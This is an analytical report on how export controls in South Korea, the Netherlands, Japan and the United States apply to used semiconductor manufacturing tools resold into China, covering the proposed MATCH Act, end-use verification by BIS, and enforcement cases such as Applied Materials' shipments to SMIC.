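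Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a license to export "strategic items" and a "situational" license for unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons. Korea matters more to the secondhand trade than to the trade in new scanners because it has dealers such as SurplusGLOBAL and two of the world's largest memory makers, whose upgrades put used machines on the market. When one of those dealers sells to China, only the Korean and US governments can claim direct jurisdiction over the shipment.

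Korea based its list on that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. Whether a list covers immersion scanners depends on the value it sets for k₁, a constant in the Rayleigh formula. Both the Wassenaar and American lists use this formula to calculate a scanner's finest feature, and both set the threshold at 45 nm. Wassenaar sets k₁ at 0.35, which gives 50 nm for an immersion scanner with a 193 nm laser and an aperture of 1.35, so its list does not cover the machine. The American and Dutch rules use 0.25, which gives 36 nm for the same machine. Even with 0.25, a good dry scanner with an aperture of 0.93 is above the threshold, at 52 nm.

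If South Korea applies only the Wassenaar formula, a Korean owner can export an immersion scanner to China without a license for listed goods. South Korea could control these exports by listing such machines itself, as the Netherlands did, or by requiring a situational license in a particular case.

### Age and condition

None of these laws has a general exemption for used tools. They classify a machine by what it can do, regardless of its age. Old machines are often uncontrolled because they don't meet the thresholds.

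Refurbishment can change a machine's export classification. The American entry for immersion scanners depends partly on overlay, with cutoffs at 1.5 and 2.4 nm. An upgrade that improves overlay can move a scanner into a stricter category, and replacing a chamber can do the same for an etcher. The seller therefore has to classify the machine in its current state, which may not be clear from its model number and an old export document.

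### Three machines and their owners

The examples below trace three tools through two resales and then a move within China. They assume that no owner is making weapons and that the rules described above are in force.

The first example is a 200 mm etcher, classified under entry 3B991, that was built in California and used in Germany. The German fab sells it to a Korean dealer. The United States has jurisdiction over this re-export but requires no license for Korea, and the tool isn't on the EU list. The dealer then sells it to a Chinese maker of power chips. Germany has no say in this second sale, and Korea could intervene only through its situational license. The United States requires no license if the dealer has established that the plant makes no advanced chips and the buyer isn't on the Entity List.

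Two years later the Chinese company sells the etcher to a domestic memory fab with an advanced production line. The machine doesn't cross a border, so German and Korean law can't apply. American law still does, and section 744.23 requires a license for the sale. The company would also need a license to move the machine to an advanced line of its own, because a change of end use is enough to trigger the requirement.

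The second tool is a Japanese i-line stepper. It uses 365 nm light, so with a typical aperture of 0.6 even the stricter formula gives 152 nm, more than three times the threshold. A Japanese fab can sell it to a Korean dealer without a license for listed goods, so METI has no opportunity to obtain a promise about resale through licensing.

When the dealer sells the stepper to an ordinary Chinese fab, Japan can't require a license, and Korea could do so only through its rule on unlisted goods. The United States usually can't require one, because a foreign-made stepper with little controlled American content isn't subject to the EAR, and section 744.23 covers only items that are. The stepper can even go on to an advanced Chinese fab without a US license, as long as the fab's owner isn't a footnote 5 company. If it is, the foreign direct product rule applies because Korea has no exemption, although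 a direct shipment from Japan to the same company would have been exempt.

The third tool is an NXT:1980Di that ASML delivered to a Korean memory maker in 2020. The company sells it to a Korean dealer. The machine stays in the country, and neither the Korean nor the Dutch government can require a license. The dealer then finds a buyer in China. The Netherlands can't stop this sale, because the scanner left Dutch territory years ago without a license or an undertaking attached. Korea's control list may not cover it either. But it is a 3B001 machine going to China from a country outside the US exemption, so it needs a US license, even if the buyer makes only 28 nm chips.

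Once that scanner is in China, the United States can require another license when it changes hands. If the dealer shipped it without the first license, General Prohibition Ten applies to every later owner and repair firm that knows about the violation. A scanner that ASML sent directly from the Netherlands to China is harder to control. It arrived under the exemption, and Dutch law doesn't cover a later sale to a second Chinese fab. The United States could control that sale only by treating it as a new event under the foreign direct product rule.

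| Event | American 200 mm etcher | Japanese i-line stepper | Dutch immersion scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resale | Germany to Korea: no license needed | Japan to Korea: no license needed | within Korea: no license needed |
| Korea to China | US license if the buyer is listed, makes advanced chips or won't say what it makes | US license if the buyer is a footnote 5 company | US license |
| Move within China | US license on the same grounds | US license on the same ground | US license |

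So after the first resale, only the United States has a substantial legal claim, and that claim is weakest for the stepper, the least capable lithography tool of the three. The claim is strong for the scanner, but it depends on a Korean dealer obeying an American rule about a Dutch machine. How well BIS can check the dealer's compliance is a separate problem.

### Korean-owned fabs in China

Korean chipmakers also take machines to China without selling them. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. Under American law, shipping a tool from Korea to China is a re-export even if the tool stays in the same corporate group.

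Both companies had "validated end-user" status, a standing permission to receive controlled tools at named plants, until BIS withdrew it effective December 31, 2025. The agency said it would license what the existing fabs needed to keep running, but not capacity expansions or technology upgrades. It then gave each company an annual license for 2026, so both need new approval for 2027.

The change lets Washington refuse each year, which makes a large planned transfer of used machines from Korea riskier for the owner. It also matters when the owner sells machines. A sale of American tools from one of these plants to a Chinese chipmaker would be an in-country transfer, and for 3B001 machines it would need its own license.

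### What the MATCH Act would add

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is meant to fill several of these gaps at once. Members of the US Congress introduced House and Senate versions in April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026; U.S. Senate, 2026).

Both would create a country-wide ban, requiring licensing officials to refuse applications to send certain tools anywhere in China, whoever the buyer was. The ban would cover every immersion scanner, and the original House bill specifies that this applies regardless of overlay or other measures of performance. That would remove the distinctions between models that current American and Dutch rules depend on. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the House sponsor's office, makes clear that the ban is meant to cover tools for older chips too.

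Beyond the named tools, officials would add anything that China can't yet make well enough in quantity. Under the U.S. Senate bill, China would pass that test only if its suppliers could meet 75% of the demand from all countries of concern and advanced chipmakers elsewhere were at least as willing to use the Chinese tool as the market leader's. Immersion scanners would therefore remain on the list for years.

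The second restriction would bar almost everything American law can reach from going to "covered facilities". These include Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips and all plants belonging to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei or any Chinese toolmaker, along with their subsidiaries and joint ventures. *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports supporters as saying that this would stop the five chipmakers from buying tools for an older plant and later moving them to an advanced one. Under present law BIS has to detect that move after it happens, while the bill would keep the older plant from getting the tool at all.

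The original U.S. House of Representatives bill goes further and covers any plant that one of these companies has ever owned or controlled. This matters because whole factories change hands in this trade, and selling one to an unlisted buyer would not lift the restrictions on supplying it with equipment. The bill could also punish an innocent buyer indefinitely.

Third, the bill would require a license to service tools at covered facilities. According to ChinaTalk, American toolmakers already may not service tools in China's advanced fabs, while the Netherlands and Japan let their companies do so, even for machines they could no longer sell there. It is disputed whether fabs could manage without the toolmakers.

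All this depends first on diplomacy, because the original bills give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they don't, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies, through the foreign direct product rule or by restricting the American components that go into their machines.

### How the bill changed

House members softened the bill before voting on it, replacing the original text with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), the committee approved the bill on April 22 by 36 votes to 8, after adopting one more amendment from Baumgartner by voice vote. In June, Baumgartner proposed adding much the same text to the annual defense bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*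 (2026).

| | Original bills, April 2026 | House texts of late April and June |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Applications to export | policy of denial | presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered plants | license, with a policy of denial | license |
| Expiry | after five years (House), none (Senate) | after five years |

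Unlike a presumption of denial, a policy of denial leaves hardly any room for exceptions. Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment dropped the country-wide ban on cryogenic etchers, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures, so immersion lithography is now the only technology named in such a ban. The later House texts also call for officials to consider parts, such as lasers, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place.

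The longer deadline gives Chinese fabs more time to stockpile machines. They bought 89 NXT:1980i machines in 2025, according to a count published this year by CTS, the Washington think tank. At that pace they could buy about 37 more in 150 days and 59 in 240. For any extension, the bill requires officials to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

ChinaTalk describes the two original bills as identical in substance and expects the law to make the controls almost permanent. Neither claim fits the House version well, because it has a five-year limit and a wider definition of covered plants. The later House texts also include an odd clause stating that the law is not intended to make officials adopt controls that allies don't match. An administration reluctant to act could cite this clause as an excuse.

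### Used tools and tools already in China

The bill makes no exception for age or previous use. It can apply to any foreign-made tool that has any controlled American content or contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Few machines with a control computer would be outside its scope.

The bill would greatly change the rules for the stepper in the example above. A Korean dealer can currently sell it without a US license to most Chinese fabs, including Hua Hong's, if the buyer isn't a footnote 5 company. Under the bill, the US would claim jurisdiction over a sale to any Hua Hong plant and would normally refuse it. A small Chinese sensor maker outside the covered group could still buy the stepper freely, because the country-wide ban doesn't cover i-line tools.

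The original bills define servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, overhauling and refurbishing, in person or remotely. A firm that sold a used tool to a covered plant would therefore need one permission for the machine and another to install it.

The bill would restrict what a scanner's owner in China could do with it next, but would not remove the machine or forbid its use. The country-wide controls extend to in-country transfers, so a sale of an immersion scanner from one Chinese mature-node fab to another would need a US license that officials would normally deny. The June text also names machines exported or re-exported from countries of concern, which would cover a Chinese owner reselling to Russia. On paper, this is the first rule that would clearly cover the resale of a Dutch scanner to a second Chinese owner, but two Chinese companies may have no reason to apply to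 Washington for a license.

The country-wide controls would exempt fabs that already exist when the law takes effect, as long as a company based outside the countries of concern continues to own and operate them. Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese fabs fit that description, though they would still need their annual licenses. The exemption would end if a plant passed to a Chinese owner. Because that buyer could acquire the machines by buying the company that owns them, the US government would have to decide whether the takeover itself counted as a transfer.

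If allies don't adopt matching controls, the June text would require the Commerce Department to extend American controls to their companies. It lists possible methods, including ending the EAR's exemptions for allied suppliers and clarifying how General Prohibition Ten applies to foreign tools and their servicing, but officials could choose others. When the new controls took effect, the head of BIS would have to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers to explain their obligations, which would make it hard for the companies to claim they didn't know the rules.

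### The vote in Congress and the allies' objections

The House passed its version of the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*). That month Beijing denounced the plan to add the MATCH Act and two other technology bills to the bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). House and Senate negotiators then had to agree on a common text.

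Tim Scott of the Banking Committee, the last senator whose consent was needed, gave it on December 3, 2026. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported the next day that the three measures would go into the final package with few changes. One change would require US permission for servicing instead of banning it outright. Negotiators had not released the text by then, so it was unclear whether allies would have 150 days, 240 days or some other period. On December 5, Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, relaying Politico, still said only that the defense bill might include the MATCH Act, with a final vote due before the holidays. The act was therefore not yet law on that date, though Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

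The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what ASML may sell. In mid-November it told Politico that the US bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. On November 26 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. According to Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*, the act would not overrule Dutch law, but it could block a sale that the Dutch government had approved.

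In June Sjoerdsma told parliament that he shared the security concerns but preferred to judge license applications one at a time, according to Arthur Zhang of The Epoch Times. ASML has revenue at stake, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29% in 2025. Case-by-case licensing may well be the better way to handle new scanners, but it doesn't cover a machine that a Korean owner resells, because no one applies to the Dutch government for a license.

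The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on November 30 that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that there was no leakage from Europe's controls, according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. That may be true of shipments from Europe, but the same limit in EU law leaves him little means of knowing about later ones. On December 2 the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". Pete Ricketts, its main sponsor in the Senate, has refused to change it to protect European industry, and the White House has told EU officials that the initiative belongs to Congress.

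China has prepared a response that would affect dealers as well as toolmakers. Zhang reports that rules issued in April allow Chinese authorities to freeze the assets of foreign companies, fine them and restrict their trade if they help carry out foreign laws that Beijing considers improperly extraterritorial. A Korean dealer who agrees to sell a used scanner to a Chinese customer could then break American law by delivering it and risk Chinese penalties by canceling the order.

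## Checks on buyers by sellers and governments

American law can be enforced against a tool's third owner only if someone learns of each sale and checks the buyer. Sellers make the first checks before they ship, and government officials make the later ones. This system works better for a new machine that goes straight from the toolmaker to a fab than for a used one that passes through two dealers and a warehouse on the way.

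### What sellers check

The first document is the buyer's end-use statement, which names the company that will use the tool, the address where it will be installed and what it will make. A chipmaker that wants an etcher for a particular production line can fill this in truthfully. When a dealer buys the same etcher for stock, nobody knows yet who will use it, so an honest dealer can only give a warehouse address and promise to ask the next buyer the same questions.

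The seller then compares the names and addresses in the deal with government lists. Besides the Entity List, BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose legitimacy its officials could not confirm. Screening software is good at catching a listed company that uses its own name or a variant spelling, but it misses unlisted intermediaries and new subsidiaries. The BIS rule on companies half owned by listed ones, suspended in November 2025, would have required sellers to trace ownership too.

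Finally, the seller has to judge whether the buyer's story makes sense. BIS publishes a list of red flags, and a seller who ignores them may later be treated as having known about a violation. Some fit the secondhand trade badly. One is a customer who declines installation, training and maintenance, but buyers of tools sold "as is" routinely do this. Another is a freight company's address given as the final destination, but used tools often go into storage first. A dealer who refused every sale that showed one of these signs would turn away many honest customers.

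### The check before a license

If a sale needs a license, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send someone to visit the buyer before deciding whether to grant one. This pre-license check confirms that the company exists, occupies the address it gave and has a plausible use for the goods. Such checks are rare, with 54 carried out in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, or more than 560 for each check.

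That ratio makes licensing look more careless than it is, since officials can refuse an application, or approve one from a company they know well, without a visit. The bigger limitation for used tools is that most sales of 200 mm machines need no license, so officials receive no application and have no reason to visit in advance.

### The visit after shipment

Nearly all American end-use checks take place after delivery. Of the 1,840 that BIS completed in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications.

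The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes five steps. A specialist in the United States picks out risky shipments, then notifies the foreign government or company. An export control officer, usually based at an American embassy or consulate, visits the site and collects evidence. The specialist records the result and proposes a rating, which a supervisor approves. If the result is bad, the specialist puts the companies involved on a watch list and may open an investigation.

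An officer visiting a fab can compare the serial number on a tool with the one on the shipping papers, ask to see the machine running and look through purchase records. These checks can establish that a specific machine was at a given address on a given day. For a large tool such as a scanner, the finding stays useful for some time, because a fab that moved it would have to disconnect it, rebuild it elsewhere and qualify it again. A small tester could be moved the same day, which would make the finding out of date.

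Visits are much weaker evidence of what a machine makes. One immersion scanner can work on 28 nm and 7 nm wafers in the same week, and an officer can't tell the wafers apart by looking. That would take process records or a sample under an electron microscope, and an engineer who can interpret them. A visit also can't show whether the owner will later upgrade the machine, move it to another line or sell it, and if that happens the file will still record that everything was in order.

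The way specialists choose shipments also makes used tools harder to find. They start from shipping records, license records and intelligence reports. An exporter files a record with the US government when goods leave the United States, but a German fab that sends an American etcher to South Korea files nothing with the US government unless it needs a license. A specialist will probably never hear of that sale without a tip.

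Checks can also miss older exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that one specialist looked back 12 months and another as far as five years. Even a five-year search would miss a first export from 2018. The specialists sorted through millions of shipping records largely by hand, using searches and spreadsheets.

### How many officers there are

BIS had only 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The total was still 12 in mid-2025, according to *BIS head defends budget hike request* (Axios, 2025). A year later, the head of BIS told Congress that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked in written testimony for money to raise the number to 65 (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The 25 may include posts that BIS has funded but not yet filled.

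Export control officers made about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,620. There are about 12 officers, many of whom cover several countries, so each made about 135 checks, or more than two a week. At the same pace, 65 people could make nearly 8,800 checks a year. That would be a big improvement, but the checks cover everything from aircraft parts to laboratory instruments. Even if every check American officials made in fiscal 2025 had been on a tool sold by SurplusGLOBAL, the Korean dealer, they would not have covered all of the roughly 2,300 tools it trades in an average year.

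Other government employees, including special agents who travel from the United States, make the remaining 12% of checks. In a study of firearms exports, the congressional watchdog GAO found that BIS also used staff of the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports, and had no guidance to make sure those staff were qualified and impartial. A visitor without technical training might find it harder to check chipmaking equipment in a cleanroom than a crate of rifles.

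### Visits in China

Under a 2004 understanding between the US and China, BIS asks China's commerce ministry to arrange its officers' visits to Chinese fabs, and the ministry sends an official along. The company therefore knows that the officers are coming, and the Chinese government can delay or prevent a visit. For most licensed exports worth more than $50,000, the seller also has to get a statement about the end user from the same ministry.

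Since October 2022, if a government blocks a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can begin moving the company to the Entity List. The threat seems to have worked, although the end of China's pandemic restrictions helped too. The figures below come from a separate audit covering China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026).

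| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

The five-year total is 642 verifications for about 9.35 million exports, or one in 14,600. This ratio is not a fair measure of coverage. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because many exports, such as farm products, either fall outside its authority or pose too little risk to justify a visit. BIS doesn't publish the more useful figure, the share of controlled chipmaking tools that officers have visited. Congress has since required annual reports related to end-use checks, according to Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025). These reports concern companies on BIS's restricted lists,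 so they may not cover the ordinary mature-node fabs that buy most used tools.

China could tighten its terms for on-site checks. In 2026 its authorities treated companies' acceptance of foreign requests for such checks without permission as a violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026). The rule covers China's exports of strategic minerals, not chipmaking tools. But it shows that Beijing wants to decide which foreign officials enter Chinese companies, and nothing obvious would stop it from writing a similar rule for fabs.

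### Dutch, Japanese and South Korean checks

Comparable figures are not available for the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. All three countries rely mainly on documents and on the exporter. Dutch customs handles license applications. Japan's trade ministry publishes a list of foreign organizations that exporters should treat with caution, and it inspects exporters' compliance in Japan. A specialized South Korean agency helps companies classify their goods and screen buyers.

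These checks can work well when a large toolmaker sells a new machine, because the company knows its customer and wants to keep its licenses. They give officials much less information once the first buyer resells the machine.

### What happens after a bad result

BIS gives each check one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the user is following the rules, and "unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, for example because the company refused to cooperate or was not at its address.

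Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, 544 were favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Officers found signs of a violation in fewer than 6% of the checks. BIS cites the nearly 20% with unsatisfactory results as evidence that its checks are effective. The checks did identify companies that deserved suspicion, but officers couldn't complete most of the checks in that 20%. BIS also chose these shipments because they looked risky, so neither percentage measures how common violations are in general.

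An unverified result for a used tool could have an innocent explanation. The dealer may have legally sold the machine before the officer arrived, or moved to a cheaper warehouse. If it was sold, the officer has to find the next owner, and how far that search gets depends on which records the dealer kept and is willing to share.

Follow-up has been poor even in simpler cases. In the Russia audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined 157 checks and found that 111 lacked supporting records in the BIS case system. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the officer's report. The sample included every unsatisfactory check and only 25 favorable ones, so the figures may not apply to all checks, but investigators need the evidence most when a check is unsatisfactory. BIS also failed to put the companies from 15 of the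 94 unverified checks on its watch list, and it took more than a year to add those from another 23.

The China audit uncovered similar problems. Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in the system long after they should have been closed. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, for goods worth $1.75 million in total. The other 76 had missed BIS's deadlines of five or ten days, half of them by more than a year. Managers didn't know about any of this until the auditors told them, partly because the software can't send reminders. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations and has since dealt with the companies it had failed to flag.

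BIS could fix many of these record-keeping failures with better software and more supervisors. It would be harder for BIS to learn about sales that nobody reports.

### How knowledge fades with each resale

Officials can quickly lose track of used tools as they are resold. Suppose each resale has an 80% chance of leaving a record that officials can find, and that they never find a tool again after missing one resale. After three resales they can trace 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the tools. If officers then visit 5% of those, they reach about 2.6% of all the tools. The 80% and 5% figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate.

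| Resales | Tools still traceable | Tools visited, as a share of all tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 80% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 64% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 51% | 2.6% |

The result depends heavily on the share of resales that leave a record. If only 60% do, officials can trace 22% of the tools after three sales and visit 1.1%. If 95% do, they can trace 86% and visit 4.3%. Visiting a new random 5% of the traceable tools every year for a decade would cover about 40% of them at least once, or around a fifth of all the tools if about half are traceable.

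The calculation also assumes that every sale is equally likely to go unrecorded, but a few secretive dealers might account for most of the gaps. If a fifth of the tools always went through such dealers and the rest never did, officials could still trace 80% after three sales instead of 51%. However, a buyer with something to hide would choose one of those dealers, so the tools that officials most want to find are probably the most likely to disappear from the records.

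Recording every resale would raise the share of tools visited from 2.6% to 5%, as would roughly doubling the number of visits. Records would also let officials choose which machines to visit. The House Select Committee on the CCP has recommended that equipment exporters notify BIS of their exports and sell only to final users. If the second requirement applied to used tools, a chipmaker could no longer export its surplus to a dealer, and much of the trade would have to change its business model or stop.

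### Why Samsung and SK hynix stored their old tools

Owners can also prevent a questionable resale by not selling. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that Samsung and SK hynix had been storing used machines in warehouses since 2022 instead of selling them. Its sources were three traders of secondhand equipment, according to Mobile World Live. The two chipmakers had been major suppliers to the used market, bundling old tools for dealers, who then auctioned them.

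Traders gave two reasons why Samsung and SK Hynix halted sales of used chipmaking equipment. The companies feared that machines would end up in China and cause trouble with the US government, which had tightened its controls in October 2022. One trader also said that some Chinese buyers were reselling equipment to Russia, so a Korean company could face criticism over sanctions because of a sale it had no part in. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said it would hurt relations with the United States if the companies' tools reached the Chinese chipmakers SMIC or YMTC, as Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Hynix Halt Sales of Used Semiconductor Equipment* reports.

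No law clearly required Samsung and SK hynix to stop selling used machines. American guidelines for companies that receive chip subsidies limited how much they could expand production in China but did not specifically address used tools, according to Park in *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China*. Samsung said it followed US export rules but neither confirmed nor denied that it was holding machines back. SK hynix declined to comment. Park describes an end to sales to Chinese buyers, while the other two accounts describe a halt to sales in general. A company worried about later resales would have good reason to stop selling to everyone, since a dealer in Singapore, for example, could resell to China.

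Neither company has published what storage costs. Asia Business Daily describes thousands of machines that were too valuable to scrap. Rent is probably a smaller expense than the sale price the owner gives up while the tools get older. SurplusGLOBAL's marketplace listings are worth at most $500,000 per tool on average, so 2,000 stored tools could tie up as much as $1 billion. The actual sum could be very different, because memory makers' tools may be worth more or less than the average listing, and nobody outside the companies knows how many are in storage.

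By 2026 the two companies were reusing old tools in their own plants, according to the Electronic Times, so it is unclear whether the practice continues. The effect on dealers is the same, but in 2022 the companies were avoiding a political risk, and in 2026 they are short of equipment during a boom. If the shortage ends and American policy stays the same, they will have to decide again what to do with their surplus, possibly including machines stored since 2022.

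The episode suggests that fear of angering the US government can keep more tools off the market than the law does. The two companies it deterred had a lot to lose, including plants in China that depend on permission from Washington. A small dealer with no plants or subsidies at risk has less reason to hold back.

### A wafer cutter for Chengdu GaStone

One of the few American criminal cases over chipmaking equipment concerns the DTX-150, a modest machine made by Dynatex International in California that scribes finished wafers and breaks them into separate chips. Chengdu GaStone, a Chinese company, wanted one but needed a license because it had been on the Entity List since August 2014.

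According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Arrested in United States for Alleged Scheme*, two Chinese nationals, Han Li and Lin Chen, approached Dynatex in the name of an intermediary that claimed to be the user. *Chinese National Pleads Guilty To Illegally Exporting Semiconductor Manufacturing Machine*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, reports that Chen later admitted to arranging the sale in December 2015 and concealing the real customer. Li is believed to be in China. End-use statements and list screening are weak against this kind of deception because the seller has only the intermediary's name to check. An officer visiting GaStone might have found the machine, but would first have needed a reason to go there instead of to the company on the paperwork.

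A grand jury indicted the two in 2020. Police arrested Chen in Chicago in 2024, and in February 2025, more than nine years after the sale, the court sentenced her to four months in prison and a $5,000 fine. Export cases generally take four to five years to investigate and close, according to the Russia audit, so a tool can change hands again before even an ordinary case ends.

Nothing in the official documents suggests that the machine was secondhand. The buyers went directly to its manufacturer.

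### Applied Materials' shipments to SMIC

The largest penalty for exporting chipmaking tools came from a case in which the buyer was known. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million over shipments to SMIC. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) lists 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022. The company delivered equipment for ion implanters in 54 of them and tried to in the other two.

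Applied had built this equipment in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped it directly to China. In September 2020, BIS told Applied that it needed a license to send certain items to SMIC. In December, BIS added SMIC to the Entity List. The company applied for licenses but also sped up a plan it had begun earlier that year. It partly built the machines in Gloucester, sent them with nearly all the remaining parts to South Korea for assembly and testing, and then shipped them from there to SMIC.

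Applied's trade staff believed that enough work in South Korea would "substantially transform" the machines into foreign products outside American jurisdiction. That test comes from customs law and is not in the export regulations. Applied's software correctly identified SMIC as the customer and automatically blocked the shipments, but employees manually overrode the block whenever a shipment passed the company's own checklist.

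Commercial pressure helps explain the mistake. SMIC was waiting for implanters to expand one of its fabs, and Applied's managers worried that foreign competitors would take the business. They estimated the implanter sales at stake at $112 to $150 million a year, and all sales to SMIC at more than $1 billion. The order treats the legal theory as a misunderstanding, not a pretense. Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to two audits of its exports to China, and the employees responsible no longer work there, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

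These machines were new too, but the Korean site had mainly refurbished old implanters before Applied began finishing new ones there. BIS held that a machine whose production began in the United States doesn't become foreign through assembly and testing abroad that adds few or no parts from elsewhere. By the same logic, a dealer can't free a used American etcher from export controls by overhauling it in South Korea with American parts.

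The order also gives a rare count of machines that could later reach the used market. SMIC bought 180 tools from Applied between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, most of them legally and without a license, and many are still running. If SMIC sells one to another Chinese fab, a BIS specialist may have no earlier license file to start from.

### No prosecution over a used tool

The case closest to the secondhand trade is about trade secrets. Guy Galanti was a senior manager at Green Technology Investments, an Arizona company that services and sells remanufactured chip testers, according to ABC15's *Scottsdale man sentenced for conspiring to steal semiconductor trade secrets*. He sent technical material to the operator of a competing company in Taiwan, which cost his employer an estimated $150,000 to $250,000, the Arizona Daily Star reports. In June 2026 a judge sentenced him to time served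 and three years of supervised release. The case shows that refurbishers' technical knowledge is valuable enough to steal, but nobody accused him of exporting a machine illegally.

| Case | Goods | Secondhand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaStone | one wafer cutter | no sign of it | four months in prison for one defendant |
| Applied Materials | equipment for 56 ion implanters, including two attempted shipments | no | $252.5 million penalty |
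| Galanti | trade secrets for remanufactured testers | yes, but not an export-control case | time served and supervised release |

Prosecutions over the export of used chipmaking tools are hard to find in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, and the United States doesn't seem to have many either. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported criminal convictions of 65 people and companies in fiscal 2025, along with 53 administrative actions. Its descriptions mention no used chipmaking tools, but some are only a few words long, so a case involving them could be on the list.

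Rising penalties don't show that BIS is catching more sellers of this kind. Its administrative penalties grew from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, but $95 million of the 2025 total came from a single settlement with Cadence, which makes chip-design software. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS had already doubled the 2025 total. The Applied settlement alone was enough to do that. Large American companies keep detailed records, answer subpoenas and can pay, while a broker abroad may have few records and no assets in the United States. Losing access to American goods would still be a serious punishment for a broker who deals in American tools.

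Most sales of old tools are legal, which must partly explain the missing cases. But some used machines, such as a plasma etcher that private researchers at C4ADS traced to Russia, reach places that controls should have kept them out of.

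## Spare parts, servicing and software after the sale

A machine that gets past license officers and inspectors still has to run for years in its new owner's fab. Parts wear out, alignment drifts, and some breakdowns need a specialist. A government that can't take the machine back may still be able to limit its output by stopping companies from supplying parts and engineers. How well that works depends mostly on the type of tool and its age.

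### What a tool needs to keep running

The gases that a plasma etcher uses to cut patterns into a wafer also gradually eat away the ring around the wafer, the chamber liners and the rubber seals, so the fab replaces these parts after a set number of hours. Residue also clogs the vacuum pumps. Each time technicians open the chamber, they have to clean it, pump it down and run test wafers before production can resume.

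An immersion scanner's laser fires thousands of pulses a second, and the electrical discharge that produces the light erodes the electrodes, so the laser chamber has to be replaced periodically. The stages that carry the wafer and the mask also wear. An old i-line stepper is easier to maintain because its light comes from a mercury lamp that the fab's own technicians can change.

Calibration becomes more demanding as features shrink. A common rule of thumb is that a layer can be misaligned with the one below by a quarter to a third of the width of the smallest feature. For 130 nm features, the limit is more than 30 nm, which an aging machine can meet for years. For the 38 nm lines an immersion scanner prints in one exposure, it is roughly 10 to 13 nm. Multiple patterning tightens it to a few nanometers, because several exposures have to line up within the same layer. Engineers keep a scanner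 within the limit by printing test wafers, measuring the errors and loading corrections into the machine.

Software can also stop a used tool from running. Toolmakers often license the software only to the first buyer, so a later owner may have to pay again for updates and diagnostic programs. The toolmaker also has far more data than an independent engineer who looks after a handful of scanners. ASML's *Customer support* describes software that detects productivity problems in a customer's fab, and a large database of performance studies to compare the fab with.

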